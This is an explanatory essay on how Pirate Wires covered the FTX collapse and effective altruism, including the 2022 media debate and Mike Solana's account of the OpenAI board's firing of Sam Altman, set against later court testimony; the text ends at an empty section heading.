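# Pirate Wires on the FTX collapse and effective altruism

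## What were Pirate Wires, FTX and effective altruism in November 2022?

Pirate Wires is an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana, an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, started it as a newsletter in 2020. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent billions of dollars of its customers' money. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Part of the movement works on risks from artificial intelligence. Pirate Wires wrote about the collapse within two weeks, and a year later it attacked the movement at length. Judging whether the collapse led to that attack requires some knowledge of who the parties were when FTX failed and what each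 had at stake.

### Pirate Wires and Founders Fund

In the note that launched the Pirate Wires website, Solana recalls spending the summer of 2020 watching San Francisco "crumble" while prominent writers treated the disorder as normal and even necessary. He disagreed, found that plenty of readers did too, and hired writers and editors to help him. Suderman (2022) profiled him for the magazine Reason in June 2022, in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, and described him as an outspoken critic of moralizing, pessimistic technology journalism. Pirate Wires was then still a newsletter on Substack, a service that lets writers sell subscriptions to email newsletters. It later became a company with four strands of coverage, its own site and a paywall.

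The money for that expansion came after FTX failed. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana (2024) wrote in July 2024 that he had raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, or in about January 2023. Pirate Wires was therefore smaller when it covered the collapse than when it later reported on AI safety organizations. Brandon Gorrell, whom the newsletter directory Reletter's *Pirate Wires* page lists as managing editor, wrote the outlet's article on the collapse, *Twitter vs the Cathedral* (2022), published on 20 November 2022. Solana wrote the attack on effective altruism a year later.

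In 2022 Solana was a vice president at Founders Fund and ran its branding. He has stayed at the firm, which now lists him as chief marketing officer and as the founder of Pirate Wires. Founders Fund is part of the circle of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Both Thiel and the firm reportedly helped to fund Pirate Wires, though Solana maintains that Pirate Wires is fully independent.

Founders Fund had very little cryptocurrency left to protect when FTX collapsed. It first bought Bitcoin in 2014 and added to its holdings for eight years, but by March 2022 it had sold the vast majority of its crypto for about $1.8 billion, according to *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund made more than $1B offloading 8 years of crypto investments* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023), which drew on the Financial Times. Within about a year of the collapse, between late summer and early fall of 2023, the firm put $100 million into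 Bitcoin and another $100 million into ether, according to a Reuters report cited in The Block's *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund invested $200 million in bitcoin and ether* (2024).

The overlap is harder to dismiss in AI. *OpenAI's Recent Share Sale For Employees Was 65% Larger Than Previously Reported* (Mohamed, 2023), a May summary of Business Insider's reporting, named Founders Fund among the investors who bought $495 million of OpenAI shares from employees, at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm invested in OpenAI again in 2025. It has since co-led a $30 billion round for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. With stakes in both companies, Founders Fund has an obvious interest in how governments and the public treat AI developers, and Solana is one of its officers.

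Pirate Wires discloses some of its financial ties to readers. Solana is open about his job at Founders Fund, which is listed in his author profile on Reletter. In the website's launch note, he disclosed that he had invested in Substack, the service he was leaving. A December 2024 Pirate Wires story about the betting company Kalshi disclosed that Kalshi's rival Polymarket was one of the outlet's advertisers. But *About Us*, the outlet's description of itself, names no investors and does not mention Founders Fund. A more awkward omission is in Solana's *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, from November 2023, about the board's firing of chief executive Sam Altman. Solana goes through the conflicts of interest of three OpenAI directors but never mentions that his own employer had bought shares in the company some months before. Anyone holding those shares had a financial stake in how the dispute ended.

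In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana wrote that "the more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us." He seems to have meant opinions, which the outlet shares very openly, though financial interests are harder to find.

### How FTX failed

FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers deposit money or coins, trade them, and expect to withdraw them on demand. Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019 and ran it from the Bahamas. In 2017, he had co-founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that bet on cryptocurrencies with its own and borrowed money. Caroline Ellison was Alameda's chief executive in 2022, but Bankman-Fried was its main shareholder and directed her investments day to day, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026), a review of a book on the case.

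According to the wiki Timelines' *Timeline of FTX collapse*, customers' money reached Alameda through a backdoor in the exchange's software. The wiki discloses a possible conflict of interest, since FTX money paid for some of its other pages. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, is believed to have built the backdoor at Bankman-Fried's request, and Ellison said four people knew about it. FTX lent the money to Alameda, which pledged FTT as collateral. FTT was a token that FTX itself had created, and it gave holders a discount on trading fees. Alameda then used billions of dollars of customers' deposits to pay for its investments.

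The weakness of this arrangement was that FTT, the collateral, was worth something only as long as people trusted FTX. It would lose its value just when FTX needed to call on it. A house pledged as collateral, by contrast, is still worth something if the lender gets into trouble.

Alameda came under strain in May 2022, when the cryptocurrencies TerraUSD and Luna collapsed and lenders began to recall their loans. On 28 September, 173 million FTT, worth more than $4 billion, moved between Alameda and FTX. The researcher Lucas Nuzzi later interpreted the transfer as FTX bailing out Alameda. None of this was public at the time.

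On 2 November Ian Allison of the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Of its $14.6 billion in assets, $5.8 billion, or about 40 percent, was in FTT, a token issued by FTX. Another $1.2 billion was in the Solana token (no relation to Mike Solana), $3.37 billion was unidentified "crypto held", $2 billion was in equity securities and $134 million was in cash. Alameda held far more FTT than was traded on the market, so it could not have sold its stake at anything like the quoted price, and much of its wealth existed only on paper. Two days later a pseudonymous researcher, Dirty Bubble Media, asked whether Alameda was insolvent.

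The doubt turned into a run after Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of Binance, a bigger exchange, announced on 6 November that Binance would sell all its remaining FTT. Binance had been an early investor in FTX and took part of its payment in FTT when it sold its stake in 2021. About 23 million tokens, worth some $585 million, had moved to Binance the day before the announcement. Ellison replied that the published balance sheet covered only some of Alameda's companies, and offered to buy the tokens at $22 each. Bankman-Fried wrote on 7 November that FTX could cover all client holdings and did not invest client assets, but he deleted the thread the next day.

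FTX recorded more withdrawals on 7 November than on any other day in its history. Customers took out about $5 billion before the exchange had to stop paying, according to *Sadly FTX*, an account posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. An exchange that still held its customers' deposits could have met every request, but a large part of FTX's deposits had gone to Alameda, which had spent them.

FTX stopped payments on the morning of 8 November. A few hours later Bankman-Fried announced a non-binding deal to sell its non-American business to Binance. FTT fell about 80 percent that day, from around $22 to below $5, which erased much of the value of Alameda's assets. Binance withdrew on 9 November after examining FTX's books. On the 10th FTX sought $9.4 billion from other rescuers while the Bahamian regulator froze its assets. On the 11th Bankman-Fried resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

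The $9.4 billion is probably the best contemporary indication of the shortfall, though it is the sum FTX asked for and no auditor had checked it. Other figures from those weeks measure different things. Reuters reported that at least $1 billion of customer funds had vanished. FTX told the bankruptcy court that it owed almost $3.1 billion to its 50 largest creditors alone, and it thought it might have more than a million creditors in all. John J. Ray III, who took over the company to wind it up, complained of "a complete absence of trustworthy financial information," which partly explains why the figures are hard to reconcile.

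Police arrested Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas on 12 December. A jury later convicted him of wire fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He still says he is innocent. His defense was that FTX suffered a bank run and would have survived if the balance sheet had not leaked. Beck points out that FTX could not pay because Bankman-Fried had already taken the customers' money, which this defense leaves out. Zhao had made the same point on the day FTX stopped paying: "Banks run on fractional reserves. Crypto exchanges should not."

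### Effective altruism and Bankman-Fried's money

Effective altruism, or EA, draws heavily on a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would save a child drowning in front of them, and Singer asks why they should feel less obliged to help a child dying in Bangladesh. Followers conclude that physical distance makes no moral difference, and many believe the same about distance in time. Some work on global health or the treatment of animals. Others work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, whose possible causes they believe include advanced AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

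One of the movement's ideas about careers is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate more. Three days after the bankruptcy, Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that Bankman-Fried had often told journalists this was the only reason he went into finance, and that he moved into cryptocurrency for the same reason. Bankman-Fried's connection to the movement went back to 2012, when he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had lunch with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of EA's largest donors. The only other donors on that scale were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy.

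Bankman-Fried gave through several organizations, and not only to EA causes. His political donations mostly went to groups aligned with the Democratic Party. A family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, promised $5 million to the investigative newsroom ProPublica for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. The most relevant organization here is the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. It said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

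Some of the money the fund awarded never arrived. The fund offered $7.5 million to the statistics site Our World in Data, whose trustees turned it down after their own checks. It awarded the startup HelixNano $10 million for work on a universal COVID-19 vaccine. A good share went to the movement's own institutions, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, a group that both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, advised. Beck puts the total for organizations connected to MacAskill at $33 million. Kahn describes MacAskill as an adviser to the fund, while Beck describes him as one of its leaders.

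The fund supported AI safety among other causes, though none of the grants Kahn lists was for it. The largest sum Bankman-Fried's businesses put into AI was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which Beck says was made with stolen customer funds. That is about three times the total the Future Fund had awarded by September.

The fund's team resigned on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill wrote in their resignation letter that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. MacAskill also said publicly that Bankman-Fried had deceived him.

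Commenters on the letter argued about how much people in the movement should have known. Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019 and then broke with the movement, wrote that a group of Alameda's first employees had quit together after about six months, unhappy with poor financial controls and Bankman-Fried's conduct. He believed EA's leaders had heard about this, but did not claim they knew of any fraud. Two people who had left Alameda at that time replied. One said the summary was inaccurate and that there was "no elaborate conspiracy." The other thought Vaughan had overstated one point but was broadly right, and remembered in Bankman-Fried "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards." This second person said they had held one of the most negative opinions of him at the company, but still did not think effective altruism had made him that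 way. These recollections deserve some caution because they were written in the week FTX collapsed, about a quarrel more than four years old, but they suggest that effective altruists had been sharing doubts about Bankman-Fried well before the Future Fund existed.

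## What did Pirate Wires publish about the collapse, and whom did it blame?

In *Twitter vs the Cathedral*, which Pirate Wires published on 20 November 2022, Gorrell treated the collapse mainly as a story about journalism. He argued that anonymous people on Twitter had broken nearly every part of it, while the established outlets that pride themselves on catching fraud in the technology industry had not. The unsigned introduction calls Bankman-Fried "at best criminally incompetent, and at worst downright villainous." Beyond FTX itself, Gorrell mostly blamed the press and the political connections he believed stood behind it. Pirate Wires did not take up the old doubts about Bankman-Fried inside effective altruism.

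### Gorrell's argument

The introduction places FTX in a longer history of the internet. The original hope was that people would share information "beyond the gatekeepers," but over about a decade the industry centralized and merged with media and government. Pirate Wires thought the FTX story showed that the older internet was returning, and cited Autism Capital as its example.

Gorrell traces the posts of Autism Capital, an anonymous Twitter account, from 6 November, when Zhao announced that Binance would sell its FTT. At first the account posted memes about the quarrel and seemed to support Bankman-Fried, congratulating him on choosing "the correct option that protects customer assets." As FTX's position worsened, the account told its followers to take all their money off every exchange immediately. It then asked them for inside information and published a series of scoops, which Gorrell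 describes as allegations.

He also credits other accounts, including foobar, which helped document the withdrawal of roughly $300 million of FTX users' funds on the day of the bankruptcy. Gorrell thought the withdrawal looked like "a hack or inside job." The crypto critic Molly White later reported that the thief left much of the money untouched for months and began laundering it shortly before Bankman-Fried's trial. The security firm Elliptic thought the laundering methods might point to criminal groups with ties to Russia. Their involvement would fit an outside hack somewhat better than an inside job, though an insider could still have helped.

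Gorrell concludes from these episodes that there is something like "total war" between citizen journalists and "an amoral, ideologically motivated media backed by the cathedral," whose aim is to control information at any cost. The blogger Curtis Yarvin coined "the cathedral" for the press, universities and officialdom, which he regards as a single ideological bloc. Gorrell does not define the term and uses it a little differently, describing the cathedral as backing the press, which Yarvin counts as part of it. He names no official or university that directed the coverage of FTX. The war is his interpretation of the events, and the scoops are not evidence for it.

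### Who exposed FTX

Gorrell's account begins four days after Allison's CoinDesk report, which started the doubts behind the run. The introduction to Gorrell's article partly allows for this, because it says the story broke first in "extremely niche publications close to the source," presumably including CoinDesk, and only then on Twitter.

Whether this helps Gorrell depends on what kind of publication CoinDesk is. Roberts (2023), in *Crypto Twitter, mainstream media, and who really exposed FTX*, argued that it operates like a traditional outlet, though it isn't one, and that a Wall Street Journal veteran runs it. This seems right, because Allison was a reporter working under his own name for a news organization, and he published details from a leaked financial document. Specialized newsrooms have long done this, and it has little in common with an anonymous account asking its followers for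 tips.

Gorrell concedes that readers can't ignore the role of some mainstream outlets. He credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting that FTX executives may have known Alameda was using customers' money, and the Financial Times with reporting that the fund Galois Capital had $100 million stuck on the exchange. He also cites Fortune's estimate that FTX spent $75 million on Bahamian property in 2022. The Journal's report concerned the central accusation in the affair, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press was at war with the people exposing FTX.

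His case is stronger as a claim about who found and explained the early warning signs. Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots, in *Understanding the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire*, introduced James Block, an independent researcher who wrote the Dirty Bubble Media newsletter, as one of the first observers to blow the whistle. The newsletter writer Max Read, in *What is this?*, wrote that perhaps the definitive narrative of the collapse so far came from a pseudonymous Twitter user, whom Gorrell also praises. Neither Bloomberg's podcasters nor Read had any obvious reason to flatter Pirate Wires.

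Washington Post columnist Taylor Lorenz made the same argument in January 2023, writing that influencers had outshone traditional media on FTX. Roberts, who edits Fortune's cryptocurrency coverage, disagreed. He pointed to reporting by CoinDesk, the Journal and Bloomberg, and added that established outlets inform the influencers themselves. He also objected to one of Lorenz's examples, the crypto personality BitBoy, whom he called a notorious promoter of pump-and-dump schemes. Roberts was defending his own trade, but he also wrote that pseudonymous writers had been important in crypto journalism for years and that the two kinds of reporting were not in a zero-sum contest.

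Roberts and Lorenz agreed that Autism Capital had repeatedly published false information and then deleted it, which undermines Gorrell's choice of the account as his hero. Newspapers make mistakes too, but readers can usually get them to publish a correction. Gorrell himself gives a small example of the problem when he reports that Autism Capital began by praising Bankman-Fried for protecting customers.

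Gorrell also overstated the damage, or at least described it loosely. He wrote of "the incineration of over $20b of profits and customer deposits" without explaining the sum or separating profits from deposits. FTX was seeking $9.4 billion from rescuers just before it went bankrupt, less than half as much. Much of the wealth that disappeared had only ever been an estimate. Investors had once valued FTX at $32 billion, and Soave (2022), in *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?*, put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $10 billion before the crash. The total could exceed $20 billion if it includes such paper wealth, but then it does not measure what customers lost. In May 2024, Pirate Wires' own podcast discussed the news that customers would be repaid in full (*We Interviewed Jack Dorsey, Apple Controversy, Fake Meat Ban, FTX*). The prospect of repayment does not excuse taking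 the money, but it suggests that "incineration" was the wrong word for the deposits.

### Was the press lenient?

Although professional reporters exposed FTX, many people at the time thought the press as a whole had gone easy on its founder. Writing in Reason the day after Gorrell's article, Soave listed news organizations that had received Bankman-Fried's money, including Vox, Semafor and The Intercept. The Intercept had received $500,000 of a $3.25 million grant when FTX failed. Soave wondered whether Bankman-Fried believed he was buying favorable coverage, and noted the many gushing magazine profiles of him.

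This is weak evidence that money bought loyalty. Soave acknowledged that the New York Times and the Washington Post, the two papers whose coverage he criticized most, were not among the recipients. Vox was a recipient, yet it published the messages in which Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk of ethics was mostly a front.

The complaint about tone is better supported. The Times let Bankman-Fried explain that he had expanded too fast and missed warning signs, and Tablet described an outburst of anger on Twitter at what many called a "puff piece." The blog Pixel Envy, in *New York Times Runs Bizarre Softball Article on FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried*, highlighted an exchange about his tweets. Bankman-Fried had been tweeting the word "What" followed by single letters, and when the Times reporter asked why, he said he was improvising. A few Twitter users worked out that posting a new tweet at the same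 time as deleting an old one would avoid alerting the accounts that archive deletions, and Bankman-Fried had removed more than a hundred posts. This is probably the best illustration of Gorrell's thesis, since amateurs noticed something that a reporter with exclusive access had not pursued.

It is less clear that ideology explains the soft coverage. Robert Kuttner (2022), in *The New York Times Is in the Tank for Crypto*, made much the same complaint from the left. He objected that the Times had compared FTX's troubles to a bank run, blamed competitors for undermining Bankman-Fried and taken his charitable intentions at face value. Kuttner thought the paper was too fond of cryptocurrency. If he was right, the Times was lenient because it admired the crypto industry, which is nearly the opposite of the hatred of technology that Pirate Wires saw in the press.

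The technology journalist Eric Newcomer gave a more careful version of the political explanation on 15 November, in the text accompanying Newcomer Pod's *SBF in Shambles* (2022). He believed the media had a blind spot for Bankman-Fried because of his effective altruism, his pedigree, his skepticism about crypto and his Democratic politics. Newcomer compared this leniency to the implicit bias that the left often talks about, in which people overlook the faults of someone who professes their values, and he did not think it was corrupt or even conscious. He also doubted that reporters could have uncovered every scandal, or that the government should have singled out FTX when its own investors seemed not to know anything was wrong.

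Newcomer's explanation fits the evidence better than Gorrell's because it accounts for both the flattering profiles and the damaging investigations. A reporter with a blind spot can still pursue a story once a document appears. A press determined to protect Bankman-Fried would have had little reason to publish what the Journal did.

### Bankman-Fried's political donations

Gorrell also criticized Bankman-Fried over his ties to the Democratic Party. According to Gorrell, Bankman-Fried gave $5.2 million to Joe Biden's presidential campaign in 2020, was the second-biggest donor to Democrats in 2022 and may have been planning to spend up to $1 billion on the 2024 election. Gorrell wrote that these ties raised questions about Bankman-Fried's relationships with "institutional centers of power." Elon Musk had gone further a few days earlier, asking whether FTX was secretly laundering money for the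 party. Hetzner (2022), in *Musk has been leaning increasingly Republican*, called that suggestion a conspiracy theory.

Soave also ranked Bankman-Fried second, after George Soros. The Washington Examiner, in *Conspicuous silence over fallen crypto king's Democratic ties*, estimated that he gave Democrats $40 million in the 2021–2022 election cycle. He spent the most that year on Carrick Flynn, who received $10 million in support and lost a nine-way Democratic primary in Oregon, according to The Washington Times (2022). The money came through Protect Our Future, a political committee that Bankman-Fried presented as a way to prepare for the next pandemic.

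Gorrell left out the Republican side. By early December Bankman-Fried was claiming that he had also given to Republicans, and that all of those gifts were "dark," meaning they went through groups that do not have to name their donors. He said he hid them because reporters were secretly liberal and he did not want the fight. Popular Information's *SBF's political scam* pointed out that, if this was true, he was one of the Republicans' top donors. He might have done more for them than for Democrats in the general election, since much of his Democratic money went to candidates who lost their primaries.

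Bankman-Fried is an unreliable source, and the reporter Teddy Schleifer did not believe that the two sums matched. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s McConnell Money Tickle* (2022), Schleifer wrote that an adviser to Bankman-Fried had called the claim flatly untrue, and suspected that Bankman-Fried was exaggerating, as he often did. Public records are more reliable, and an analysis of them for the Institute for New Economic Thinking found that donations from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues tilted toward Democrats, but that many Republicans also received large sums. It concluded that the FTX group had focused on financial regulation and wanted to keep the rules for crypto light.

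This makes the donations look more like ordinary lobbying than a sign of belonging to an ideological bloc. Molly White came to a similar view in *Not just one bad apple*, more than a year after the trial. By then, lawsuits from the bankruptcy had revealed more about how FTX bought influence, and she regarded its practices as normal in crypto.

The secret gifts also lend some support to Gorrell's side. Bankman-Fried apparently expected the press to treat a Republican donor more harshly, so he kept his gifts to Republicans secret. The journalist Glenn Greenwald argued that open gifts to Democrats won him favorable coverage, while secrecy about the Republican ones spared him scrutiny. This suggests that Bankman-Fried, who worked hard on his public image, thought reporters were biased, though it does not prove that they were.

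### Effective altruism and the outlet's other writing that autumn

Outside the tweets and lists he embedded, Gorrell never names effective altruism in the article. He does not discuss the Future Fund, MacAskill or AI safety either. He wrote about the donations as a matter of party and power. Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism was already public. Fortune had described his place in the movement on 14 November, and Newcomer had included effective altruism among the reasons the press trusted him. Gorrell could also have made the connection through the committee that paid for Flynn's campaign, because preventing pandemics is one of the movement's causes. Nine days after his article, Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *The FTX catastrophe* (2022) discussed what the collapse would do to the movement.

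Pirate Wires was publishing regularly at the time. Its newsletter number 78 closed what it called "our summer of artificial intelligence," so its interest in AI did not begin with FTX. Six more numbered issues came out before Solana's number 85 in December, so *Twitter vs the Cathedral* was only part of the outlet's work that season. The numbered podcast probably started later, in early 2023, since the episode list on My Podcast Data shows it reaching episode 50 in April 2024 at a rate of about one every eight days.

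Solana (2022) published *The Fifth Estate*, number 85, on 13 December. It was about the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on internal Twitter documents that Musk had opened to selected journalists after buying the company. Solana did not mention FTX, Bankman-Fried or effective altruism. He argued that the press had stopped criticizing government and begun to serve it, and that the big technology companies had joined them in a "dark alliance" to control what the public could discuss. Gorrell had made a similar accusation three weeks earlier, with FTX as his example.

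Solana relied on new technology to break up this alliance, rather than on amateurs as Gorrell did. He thought new technology would always undermine whoever held power. Writing a month after FTX went bankrupt, he expected blockchain, the technology underlying cryptocurrencies, to be among the threats to the technology giants. Musk recommended the essay the day after it was published.

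## What was its case against effective altruism, and what did FTX add to it?

Pirate Wires turned against effective altruism a year after FTX failed, in response to events at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, Solana blamed the firing on "a handful of decel cult members," by which he meant effective altruists on the board. ("Decel," short for decelerationist, is a hostile term for someone who wants to slow AI development.) He did not mention FTX or Bankman-Fried. Other writers had by then spent a year arguing about whether the fraud discredited the movement, but the case they debated had little in common with his.

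### The firing and Solana's explanation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a company that could raise money from investors, with the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman resigned, Microsoft offered both men jobs, and at least 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board gave in, and of the four who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

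Solana was writing when almost nobody outside the board knew what Altman was supposed to have done. Ordinary directors, even ruthless ones, want a company to succeed because they have a stake in it, and he believed that nobody on OpenAI's board had one. People with no financial motive act for status, he reasoned, and these directors wanted status only among effective altruists. In his account, the movement began by looking for important causes that others neglected, but existential risk overtook the rest, and fear of AI became an "obsessive faith for atheists." He considered Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, the person with the most status in the movement and called him its pope. He concluded that directors who wanted the approval of such people would try to cripple the leading AI company, and that the board had acted for "a kind of doomsday cult."

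Solana's evidence of membership in the movement is about Toner and McCauley. He describes both as "wed to Open Philanthropy," whose funder, Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Solana admits that this link to Anthropic looks tenuous. Both women sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. McCauley was also on the U.K. board of the Effective Ventures Foundation, which connected her to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner had publicly criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Solana lists no ties to the movement for D'Angelo and only wonders whether the others had talked Sutskever into it.

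### Money, status and faith

The claim about money is wrong about Sutskever, the director who did most to bring about the firing. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the independent directors held no equity, and Sutskever was not an independent director. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that he owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time. Brockman, who chaired the board until that day, testified in 2026 that his own stake had grown to almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Solana could not have known these sums in 2023, but the wording of the announcement should have made him more careful. Sutskever risked a fortune by voting for the firing, which weakens the theory that the directors misbehaved because they had nothing to lose.

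Solana also contradicts himself. He says the directors had no economic motive, but he had earlier accused at least three of them of conflicts of interest, since D'Angelo had founded a competing product and Moskovitz had money in Anthropic. A director who wanted to help a competitor would have had an economic motive to damage OpenAI.

Even if directors had no financial motive, they did not necessarily act for status. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors have a duty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a jury in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning OpenAI's mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he added that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was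 fairly standard. OpenAI had directors without shares by design, and McCauley told the same jury that its structure was meant to resist pressure from investors.

Solana bases his claim about Yudkowsky's influence on Yudkowsky's own posts. Yudkowsky commented on the firing as it unfolded and later denied having influenced the board. Solana found the denial suspicious because nobody had asked for it. But if a denial counts as evidence of influence, it is hard to see what Yudkowsky could have written that would count as evidence against it.

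The comparison with religion has more evidence behind it. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, repeated a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the human-level or better AI that OpenAI hopes to build.) Sutskever had also burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. But this behavior, the most cult-like in the story, came from the scientist behind much of OpenAI's technology, and Roberts did not know whether he belonged to the movement. People can also fear something fervently whether or not it is dangerous. Solana mocks the belief that AI could cause human extinction but gives no reason to think it false.

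### Why the board fired Altman

Much better evidence about the directors' motives came out later, when several of them testified in Musk's lawsuit. Solana had wondered whether effective altruists talked Sutskever into the firing. Sutskever's sworn account from October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, is nearly the opposite. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after a series of departures. He did not see much of Toner or McCauley in 2023. When he took his complaints to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay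 and O'Brien, 2026), Toner also testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns.

D'Angelo fits the theory even less well. Solana calls him the "lone, arguably sane board member" for agreeing to Altman's return, but D'Angelo had also voted to fire Altman and had probably asked for the evidence. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever for a majority. At least half the votes to fire Altman therefore came from people whom Solana does not connect to effective altruism.

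The directors' explanation has changed little since 2023. Soon after resigning, Toner wrote that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). In court she said there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives.

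One of the complaints about Altman came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Former directors have reputations to defend, but Murati never sat on the board, and Solana had presented her as loyal to Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. Altman told the court that he was honest. The jury sided with him, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle why the board fired him.

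The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors were entitled to fire Altman but his conduct did not require it. These findings are hard to check because OpenAI never released the full report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The new board had no obvious reason to flatter its predecessors, though a company selling AI would presumably welcome a finding that safety was not the issue.

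Solana had an early hint of this conclusion. He quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who said that the firing was not a response to malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and he turns this into a joke about Altman being "a bad texter." But if the firing had nothing to do with safety, it can hardly have been an attempt to save the world from AI.

Safety probably did matter somewhat. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their own oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court Altman's behavior would not help anyone achieve a large ambition, including building safe AGI. Directors who were worried about AI may well have been less willing than others to tolerate a chief executive they could not trust. This is a much weaker claim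 than Solana's, and it does not assume that a cult was involved.

Later evidence gives somewhat more support to Solana's suspicions about Anthropic. Sutskever thought Toner's article praising the company was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. Altman tried to remove her over the article in the weeks before his firing, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which cited the New York Times. On the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever remembers Toner as the most supportive of the idea and himself as very unhappy about it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. One of the Anthropic leaders on the call,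 Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with Open Philanthropy. However, the talks came after the vote to fire Altman, and this account of them is one man's recollection.

He was also right that the directors had botched the firing. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he admitted he had repeated several of Murati's claims without checking them. WilmerHale found that the directors had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The board's inexperience explains the chaos of that week at least as well as religious devotion does.

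### Toner's remark about destroying the company

One remark did the most to make the directors look like fanatics. Solana, citing the New York Times, writes that Toner told OpenAI's chief strategy officer that the destruction of the company "would fulfill her mission as a board member." The reported wording was that it "could be consistent with the board's mission," which allows only that the mission might survive OpenAI's destruction, but Solana's version makes that destruction sound like her goal.

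According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly. She had a case, because under OpenAI's charter the mission is fulfilled if the company's work helps others build safe AGI. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he was sure that these didn't qualify. It was still a terrible thing to say to executives who were trying to hold a company together, and Solana had no need to make it sound worse.

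### Solana's doubts about his own side

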